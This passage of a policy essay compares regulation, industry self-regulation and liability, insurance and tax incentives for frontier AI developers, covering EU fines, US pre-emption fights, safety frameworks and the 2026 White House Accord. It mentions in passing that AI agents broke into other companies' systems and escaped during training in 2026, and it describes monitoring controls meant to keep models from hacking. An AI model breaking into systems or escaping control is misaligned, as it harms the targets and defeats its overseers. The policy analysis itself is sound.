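Better detection would strengthen deterrence without any change in the cap. If the developer were certain the Commission would catch it, the expected fine would double. Stanford's Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies argued in 2024 that enforcement may matter more than legislation, and that governments will have to hire people who understand AI to enforce the rules.

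The fine is weakest against a small challenger, the kind of rival the careful developer feared. Suppose the younger rival has a turnover of €200 million. Three per cent of that is €6 million, so the alternative maximum of €15 million applies. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is €7.5 million, which is very little to a company that hopes to lead the industry.

American fines are smaller still. At the same 50% chance of being fined, a $1 million penalty under SB 53 has an expected cost of $500,000, while a delay costs hundreds of millions. A federal bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would go further, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). One violation that lasted 90 days would cost up to $22.5 million. Several violations at once would cost more, but probably still less than a valuable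 lead is worth.

California's demand that OpenAI surrender profits matches the incentive better, because the penalty grows with the gain. But it isn't enough by itself, because a company that has to return its profits only half the time still gains on average.

The power to bar a model from the market is much stronger. If a quarter of the large developer's sales were in the EU, three months of exclusion would cost it €2.5 billion in sales, or more if the model were more valuable. Exclusion also cancels the developer's head start in that market, whereas a company that pays a fine keeps the customers it has won.

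But a developer that can't sell a model in Europe can still sell it elsewhere and use it internally to build the next one. Some companies may not mind staying away. Alina Polyakova, who heads the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that Europe's focus on risk has already discouraged American firms from offering their technology there (Polyakova, in *How — and who — should govern AI?*). The Commission may also hesitate to use such a severe measure, because European businesses would lose a tool they rely on and President Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

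### State laws and the fight over pre-emption

The United States has no binding federal law written for frontier developers. The dispute is partly about whether Congress should pass one and partly about pre-emption, meaning whether federal law would override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

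The Trump administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

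Pressure may get a law changed even if the legal theory is wrong. Colorado rewrote its law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued and before any court ruled. The privacy group complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

Binding federal measures have made less progress. Polyakova called Trump's mid-2026 executive order "mostly voluntary", though she thought it could lead to more government review of models. Opponents in the Senate reportedly blocked a bill for mandatory review on 29 September, the day six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. The next day, an FTC official confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, according to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Like California, the FTC has to rely mainly on laws written before frontier AI existed.

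The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June proposal would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The version they introduced in July would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

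Trahan changed her position in November and proposed a revision under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. The revision would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, but Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

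The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one national standard for AI. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting state definitions and duties are hardest on small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Using its own assumptions, the group estimates that pre-empting state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

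On the other side, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The country's governors took a similar position, as PYMNTS reported in *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. So the two sides disagree less about how to regulate frontier developers than the argument suggests.

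Either a federal floor or a federal ceiling would give American developers common rules. A floor would leave companies with more paperwork, though the California and New York laws mostly apply to the same few developers. A ceiling is riskier because if Congress sets it too low, no state can correct the mistake. Schruers's point about small companies is stronger for the many AI laws that don't cover frontier models.

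### Capture and barriers to entry

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency or a law comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. It can begin before a law passes. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions.

It can also happen through staffing. Since contributing to the *Trust but Verify* report on SB 53, one writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly. But few people understand frontier models well, so agencies and developers hire from the same small group, and an official who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to offend it.

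Supporters of regulation can reply to the worry about capture that, under self-regulation, the industry writes the rules from the start. But a captured law can do more harm than an industry standard, because it can shut out competitors or override stricter rules elsewhere, which a standard can't do.

Governments can make regulatory capture harder by giving agencies sources of information that don't depend on the companies they regulate. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. Capturing regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany is also harder for an industry than capturing a single one in Washington, which is another reason to prefer federal rules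 that set a minimum for the states over rules that set a maximum.

Regulation can also protect large companies without regulatory capture. If compliance costs €20 million a year, that is 0.05% of turnover for the developer with €40 billion and 10% for the rival with €200 million. The usual remedy is a size threshold. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model would fall below both thresholds, and a company that can pay for such a large training run can probably afford compliance too.

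A revenue threshold could exempt the younger rival from the strictest rules even though its model is just as dangerous, which would again give the careful developer a reason to release its model. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover both companies, but the regulator would have to find and test capable models made by companies it may never have heard of.

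## The case for industry self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation point out that a regulator may struggle to find every dangerous model, while the company that trained one already has it and has usually tested it. They therefore think companies can write better standards than officials can, and write them sooner. Some want these standards to replace law permanently, while others want them to manage the risk until legislators pass laws.

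### Expertise, speed and reach

President Trump made the expertise argument on the day six companies signed the White House Accord. According to Duball, he told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. In the release decision, the developer's staff know much more than a test score. They know whether the model broke into the power plant's systems once in ten attempts or once in a thousand, and which safeguards they have already tried without success. An official who sees only the final report is more likely to forbid too much or too little.

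Companies can also change a standard quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. A developer that discovers a new danger can rewrite its policy in weeks. It can also loosen the policy just as fast, as some developers have done.

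A company's policy can apply wherever the company operates, while a law usually applies only within one jurisdiction or market. Wong's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta set it up quickly, and no single country's laws limit its work. But Meta pays for the board, and there is no agreed standard for judging its performance.

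Finally, companies can try several methods before a legislature commits everyone to one. Without that experience, the legislature would probably have to guess which method works. For example, one developer might define a dangerous cyber capability by the skill of the attacker a model could replace, and another by the targets the model can break into. A few years of use may show which definition works.

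Wong notes that lawyers and doctors regulate themselves effectively in many countries. Their professional bodies usually have legal power over members, though. A medical council can often bar a doctor from practising, but no association of AI developers can stop a member from training models.

### Why one company's disaster hurts the others

Supporters also argue that companies have a selfish reason to police their rivals, because developers partly share a reputation. If an attacker blacks out a city with one company's model, customers may become wary of every similar model and legislators may restrict them all.

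Suppose there are five large developers, and an attack using any one company's model would cost each of the others $4 billion in lost customers and emergency restrictions. If one developer releases a model with a 1% chance of causing such an attack, each of the other four can expect to lose $40 million. An inspection scheme that would prevent the release for $100 million is too expensive for any of them alone, but if the four split the cost through an industry association, each pays $25 million to avoid an expected loss of $40 million.

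The careless developer has no reason to count the other four companies' losses, so those companies need a way to make it change course. They could expel it from the association, stop sharing warnings about new attacks with it, or report it to the authorities. Competition law limits this pressure, since an agreement among rivals to delay products or shut out a competitor can be illegal. American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers both relied on the shared-reputation argument after disasters in their industries, with very different results.

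The argument also depends on outsiders being unable to tell careful companies from careless ones. If customers can tell the difference, a careful developer may gain business from a rival's accident and so have less reason to help prevent it. More openness about safety would therefore increase the market's reward for care but give companies less reason to police one another.

Events in 2026 suggest that AI developers share a reputation to some extent. The agents that broke into other companies' systems belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the Accord's promise to prevent such intrusions, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The FTC's investigation also extends beyond the two companies. These events are only weak evidence that companies will police each other, because signing a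 promise about one's own models is much easier than confronting a rival about its models.

### How a safety framework works

A single developer regulates itself mainly through a safety framework, which is in effect a set of "if, then" promises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) is a useful example because it specifies who can overrule whom.

The first step is to set capability thresholds. OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model might cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new routes. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate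 whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Next, staff evaluate the model. They begin with automated tests, which are cheap enough to repeat often. If the results suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold, specialists can examine it more closely, for instance by trying to carry out a realistic attack with it. Staff put their findings in a capabilities report.

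The threshold a model reaches determines the safeguards it needs. At High, OpenAI must have sufficient protection against misuse before it releases the model, and must secure the model against theft. Protection against misuse might mean training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, or giving only vetted customers access to its full abilities. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, and the 2025 text calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has determined which safeguards would be adequate.

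In the last step, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence on the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the decision and can reject the recommendation. The board of directors can reverse that decision, and one of its committees oversees the process.

In the release decision, the model can break into power plants "with very little human help". Whether that counts as High or Critical depends on how much help it needs and how many kinds of plant it can break into. A High rating means the developer must add safeguards before release but can keep developing the model, while a Critical rating means it may also have to stop development. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members all work for the developer, makes this judgment, which could delay the developer by months.

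The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its requirements in secret, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Such a clause can keep a careful developer from falling far behind, but it also makes the developer's promise depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

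### From testing pledges to safety frameworks

In July 2023 seven American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, also agreed with the Biden administration on eight joint commitments, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to test new models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using both their own staff and outside experts. They also promised to guard unreleased models against theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. Another commitment was to develop tools to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound.

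The remaining commitments were to share information about risks, research AI's effects on society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4. The 2023 commitments gave the industry a common list of good practices but did not set a level of danger at which a company had to hold back a model.

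One of the pledges was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical guidance on subjects such as evaluations and safety frameworks. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and worrying capabilities. The shared-reputation argument comes closest to practice here, because a company that discovers a new way to defeat safeguards can warn its rivals before an attacker uses it on them. But the Forum doesn't license models and can't fine its members.

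The Seoul commitments added a rule for when companies should not build or release a model. At a summit in South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would keep them below that level. If it couldn't reduce the risks enough, it would "not develop or deploy" the model at all.

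The Seoul signatories came from several countries and included China's Zhipu AI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. No single legislature could have bound all of them. However, each company chose its own risk thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise and still release models with very different levels of risk.

### The White House Accord

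The Accord of 29 September 2026 is mainly about whether a company's controls work. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text, which requires four layers of controls and audits in each company:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into systems.
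2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Compared with the Seoul commitments, the Accord adds a regular outside check and makes named directors responsible for following up. Its first layer also clearly covers training, when some of the 2026 escapes happened. But none of the four layers contains a capability threshold or a promise to hold back a dangerous model. The auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully approve a weak control that works as the company designed it.

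The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. For now, the Accord doesn't set a single testing method or appoint a common auditor, as Kumari noted in *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass audits that can't be compared, and a careful developer still wouldn't know how well a rival had tested its own model. Auditors may also be less independent when they are hired by the companies they audit.

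The Accord has no penalties. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC, which might be able to treat a broken promise as deception.

On 3 December, government officials and the signatories agreed on the first deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

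These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has acted, since an outsider can check whether it has hired an auditor far more easily than whether its monitoring is "robust". The order is a little odd because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they could use to judge the controls. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called the deadlines binding but added that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. A widely reported failure to meet a deadline would embarrass the company and the White House, which may be enough to make a company do something as simple as hire an auditor. Embarrassment is less likely to be enough when an auditor's finding would delay a valuable model.

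The Accord has found support among people who distrust regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" and says it charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Londono added that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The Accord itself leaves several open, including whether the public will see the audits, what an auditor should do if a company ignores the findings, and how the Accord could influence a developer that never signed.

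Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the Accord, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to the Hindustan Times. Either company may follow similar practices anyway, but the Accord doesn't commit it to do so.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Microsoft did sign the next commitment, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google, according to LaCasse. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the meeting led to ten principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published on 4 December. The principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control. They also cover the environment, dignified work and possible "existential risks", according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil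 principles*.

The principles are broader than the Accord and much less specific. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), they are meant to provide human values and limits for judging future choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, said in the same announcement that developers must ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress". In the race models, by contrast, the fastest rival sets the pace. A shared principle could help if each company already wanted to slow down and only needed to know that the others did too. But to act on it, a company would still need evidence that its rivals had slowed down.

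The principles may matter more as a step towards an agreement between governments. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at a summit in Manchester that November.

The table applies the three comparison questions to all five arrangements.

| | Who sets the standard? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
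|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The government and the companies agree on the pledges; each company fills in the details | The company's staff and outside testers | No set penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | The member companies | Each member checks itself | Pressure from other members |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Governments and companies agree on the outline; each company sets its own thresholds | The company; outsiders can read its framework | No set penalty; public criticism |
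| White House Accord, 2026 | The White House and six companies agree on the layers; each company designs its controls | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, and a board committee | No set penalty; the board committee must see that the company fixes problems |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | The participants, with the Ditchley Foundation | No announced procedure | No announced penalty |

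The middle column shows the most progress. In 2023, seven companies promised outside testing of major new models. In 2026, the Accord's six signatories, four of which had made the 2023 pledges, promised outside audits of the controls themselves. The last column has hardly changed in three years.

### Do voluntary standards keep laws away?

Wong reports critics' charge that self-regulation is a front for avoiding the penalties of ordinary regulation, or for improving a company's image without changing what it does. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

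A pledge can forestall a law even if the companies that sign it are sincere. Legislators have limited time, and opponents of a bill can point to the pledge as a reason to wait. The Accord gave opponents that argument on the same day senators reportedly blocked a bill for mandatory review. Duball described the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose.

Supporters can reply that the companies have repeatedly allowed for later regulation. They intended the 2023 commitments to last only until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", and its signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn its four layers into law over time.

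Several voluntary practices have in fact become legal duties:

- The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework has a close counterpart in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework that covers thresholds and safeguards.
- The same section requires a public report with each new frontier model, much like the reports that companies promised in 2023.
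- The 2023 pledges to attack one's own models in tests and to protect them from theft resemble duties in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to models with systemic risk.
- The pledge to make AI-generated images and sound recognisable resembles Article 50(2) of the AI Act, under which providers must mark such content in a form that software can detect.

The resemblance doesn't prove that the pledges caused the laws. EU legislators were already negotiating the AI Act when the companies made their pledges at the White House in 2023. The link is clearer in California. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature described published frameworks as a best practice that major developers had already established voluntarily, and gave uneven reporting as a reason to make reporting mandatory.

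The critics of self-regulation have the stronger argument at the US federal level. President Biden followed the 2023 commitments with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has passed no law to replace it. Voluntary standards became binding only where legislators were willing to act against some of the industry's wishes.

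If companies expect strict legislation, they have a reason to adopt a good standard first, and the public may get most of the law's protection sooner and at lower cost. Delaying a law is therefore not always harmful. But if the threat of legislation fades, companies lose that reason to keep the standard strict.

Wong warns that turning a voluntary standard into law can also lock in rules that companies wrote with their own goals in mind, especially when lawmakers lack the expertise to rewrite them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids them to make misleading claims about doing so, which is an improvement over a promise. But the developers still choose the thresholds. A careful company that sets a low threshold must by law delay releasing a model, while a rival that sets a higher one can legally release a model with the same capability.

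## The case for incentives: liability, insurance, taxes and subsidies

Supporters of incentives would let developers keep making their own safety decisions, but charge them for the harm they risk causing or pay them to reduce it. A developer would then look for the cheapest safeguard that works, and officials would not need to know which one that is.

Suppose the developer in the release decision can do more than ship or wait. It could watch its customers' accounts more closely for signs of an attack, or offer the model's hacking abilities only to customers it has vetted. As before, an attack would do $50 billion of damage to other people and cost the developer $5 billion in lost business. The table uses invented costs, in millions of dollars, and assumes that the rival ships.

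| The developer's choice | Cost of the choice | Chance of an attack | Expected total without liability | Expected total with full liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship the model unchanged | 0 | 1% | 50 | 550 |
| Monitor accounts more closely | 30 | 0.5% | 55 | 305 |
| Vet customers | 60 | 0.2% | 70 | 170 |
| Wait three months | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |

Full liability changes the developer's cheapest option from shipping the model unchanged to vetting customers, which removes four-fifths of the risk. A regulator could require vetting too, but it would first have to learn that vetting works better than monitoring, which the developer's staff would probably know sooner.

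Vetting doesn't put the developer three months behind, so it is the best choice whatever the rival does. In the original example, by contrast, full liability was slightly too weak to make the developer wait if it expected the rival to ship.

Liability, insurance and taxes on risk make unsafe conduct more expensive, while tax credits, subsidies and prizes pay for safety work. Most of these measures do little to reduce what a company gains from finishing first, so a few proposals would reduce that gain directly.

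### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If a court would regard vetting customers as reasonable care, a developer that vets them owes nothing if an attack happens anyway, and the victims bear the remaining expected harm of $100 million. The developer has little reason to look for a better safeguard that the court has never heard of.

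Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. It would therefore spend up to $110 million on another safeguard that removed the last 0.2% of risk, compared with $10 million under negligence.

Under negligence, courts also face part of the regulator's knowledge problem, because they have to decide, perhaps years later, which safeguards were reasonable. If every developer skips a safeguard to save time, each can argue that skipping it was normal practice. A court doesn't have to accept that argument, but competition could still lower the standard of care.

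The main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented. Since they receive only part of the benefit their models bring to others, they might hold back useful products. The EU accepts this drawback. In a 2024 text, the Council of the European Union calls liability without fault the only adequate way to achieve "a fair apportionment of the risks inherent in modern technological production".

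For everyday errors, it may not matter much which company is liable. Tsoy got similar results whether the model's provider or the travel agencies using it paid for accidents, presumably because they can adjust the fee the agencies pay the provider. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI providers already promise to cover their customers' losses without limit. But people who lose power in a blackout have no contract with the developer, so only liability can give them a claim.

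Even under strict liability, these victims have to prove what caused their loss. The developer will say that the attacker caused it, and nobody may know which model the attacker used.

Liability narrows the gap between careful and careless developers if victims can sue both and both can pay. A young company may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it could cause, so liability deters it much less.

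### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies strict liability to software and AI systems that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland explained in *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) that victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was at fault. A model that runs in the cloud counts as a product and its provider as the manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

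Victims would normally struggle to prove a defect because the company has the test results. The Directive lets courts order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

Courts also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, as Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains. A developer that breached the AI Act could therefore face a fine and, if the court treated the duty it broke as a product safety rule, find it harder to defend itself against victims' claims.

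The Directive has large gaps, though. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. After a blackout, a patient injured when hospital equipment failed might have a claim, but a factory that lost a week's production would not. If individuals could recover only $2 billion of the $50 billion, the developer's expected total cost would be $70 million for shipping unchanged, $65 million for monitoring and $74 million for vetting. It would choose monitoring, and the chance of an attack would be 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

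It is also unclear whether a model is defective just because it helps a criminal attack somebody else. The Directive holds a manufacturer liable when a hacker exploits a weakness in its product, but in the release decision the hacker would be using the product as a tool. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, although a company that builds it into a commercial product may be liable.

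National governments were slow to put the Directive into law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, as Matheson noted in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified or updated. Since frontier developers release new models often, the new rules should soon cover most of what they sell.

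The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in ordinary liability law, but it withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed strict liability for software and AI in October 2026, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

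### Liability in the United States

The United States has no federal liability law written for AI, so victims rely mostly on general state law about negligence, defective products and nuisance. Whether a model counts as a product is still uncertain. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in May 2025, but that early ruling by one trial court doesn't bind other courts. The case also involved harm to a user, and an AI-assisted attack on strangers would raise harder questions about causation.

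Members of Congress from both parties want to make such claims easier:

- Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would let people sue developers for negligence, under strict liability and for broken warranties, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Jones Walker's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) adds that federal and state attorneys general could sue too.
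- In September, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- In October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

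Until Congress or the courts settle these questions, a developer has to guess what an accident would cost it in court. If it thinks victims have a one-in-ten chance of winning, it will treat $50 billion of damage as $5 billion.

### How insurance changes conduct

A developer may have to pay for harm years after releasing a model. Insurance replaces that possible cost with a premium the developer pays now. The insurer can charge less for a safer model, exclude some kinds of harm, or refuse cover until it has inspected the safeguards.

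Tomei and colleagues report that when premiums rose for commercial buildings in places prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better terms. They also report that insurers covering cyberattacks charge less to companies with good security and turn away some with poor security. In AI, many companies build on the same few models, so one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers find such risks hard to price.

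The strength of the signal depends on how much the policy covers. If vetting customers cuts the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.2%, the insurer's expected payout on the first $1 billion of damage falls from $10 million to $2 million, so a fair premium falls by only about $8 million. If the policy covers the full $50 billion, the premium falls by about $400 million.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose the developer buys full cover at a fixed price, and the insurer can't see what the developer does afterwards. Vetting customers still costs $60 million, but now saves the developer only $40 million in expected lost business. It therefore ships the model unchanged and doesn't vet its customers, although it would have vetted them without insurance.

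*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways insurers can limit moral hazard, such as monitoring customers, adjusting premiums to their conduct, and refusing claims after gross negligence. Insurers can also leave customers with part of the loss. If the developer in the example had to pay the first $10 billion itself, vetting would save it another $80 million and again be the cheapest choice. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, accepts that insurance reduces harm only when such measures outweigh the moral hazard.

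An insurer that covers several developers could learn which safeguards work and require them of all its customers. But a developer can avoid the premium and the inspection by going without insurance. Unless the law requires every developer to be insured, insurance may add to the costs of careful developers without changing how careless ones behave.

### Taxes and tax credits

A tax on risk would charge the developer before any harm occurs, so even a company that a disaster would bankrupt would have to pay. The developer would owe $500 million for shipping the model unchanged but only $100 million if it vetted its customers, so it would make the same choice as under full liability. Nobody would have to trace the attack or find the victims.

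The tax is hard to set because a tax authority would have to estimate how likely the damage is before an attack, whereas a court can measure it afterward. The authority would need much of the knowledge that incentives were supposed to make unnecessary.

Computing power is easier to measure than risk, but a tax on it would also fall on safety research and on serving customers. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that a compute tax could slow innovation and make the United States less competitive. Slower progress could help if developers are racing dangerously, but it would help less if untaxed foreign rivals did not slow down too.

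A tax could also pay for safety. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* suggests spending the revenue on AI itself, including safety research. But a tax that raises money well may be poorly suited to slowing a race. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, want governments to distinguish between AI services for final use and productive investment. A tax designed to protect growth would probably spare investment, while one designed to slow a race would fall on investment in stronger models.

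In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel prefer to reward safety. They estimate that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. Developers that turn out to be unsafe would have to return their tax benefits, and the money would fund public safety work. They think these measures are politically easier than regulation, which opponents see as holding back only American companies.

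In the release decision, a credit covering more than a sixth of the cost would make closer monitoring worthwhile even without liability. The developer would choose vetting only if the credit covered more than half.

Someone still has to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could claim credits for improvements it would have made anyway. Monitoring how companies use computing power doesn't solve this problem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder.

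Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say an advantage of their credits is that they would make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. This would help a developer that skips safety research because of its cost. But if a developer skips it to save time, the credits wouldn't change the reward for finishing first.

### When cheaper computing power makes AI less safe

A government could also help developers pay for safety by making computing power cheaper. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) show how this can fail. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while a disaster harms all developers.

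Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. More computing power for safety improves these odds, but a more capable system is harder to make safe. The parameter θ (theta) is the approximate percentage by which the odds fall when performance rises by 1%. The parameters α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, grow with the computing power used for them. When developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β.

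Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, which makes α/β equal to 1. A developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and then quadruples the computing power it uses for both safety and performance, which doubles its performance. If θ is 1.5, the extra safety work doubles the odds, but the higher performance divides them by 2.8, so they fall to about 6.4 to 1, a chance of 86%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 12.7 to 1, a chance of 93%.

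When θ is high, a developer could stay as safe by spending a larger share on safety, but it would then fall behind a rival that didn't. The same condition applies in reverse to a compute tax, which makes AI safer when θ is above α/β and less safe when it is below. There is little evidence about whether θ is above or below α/β for frontier AI.

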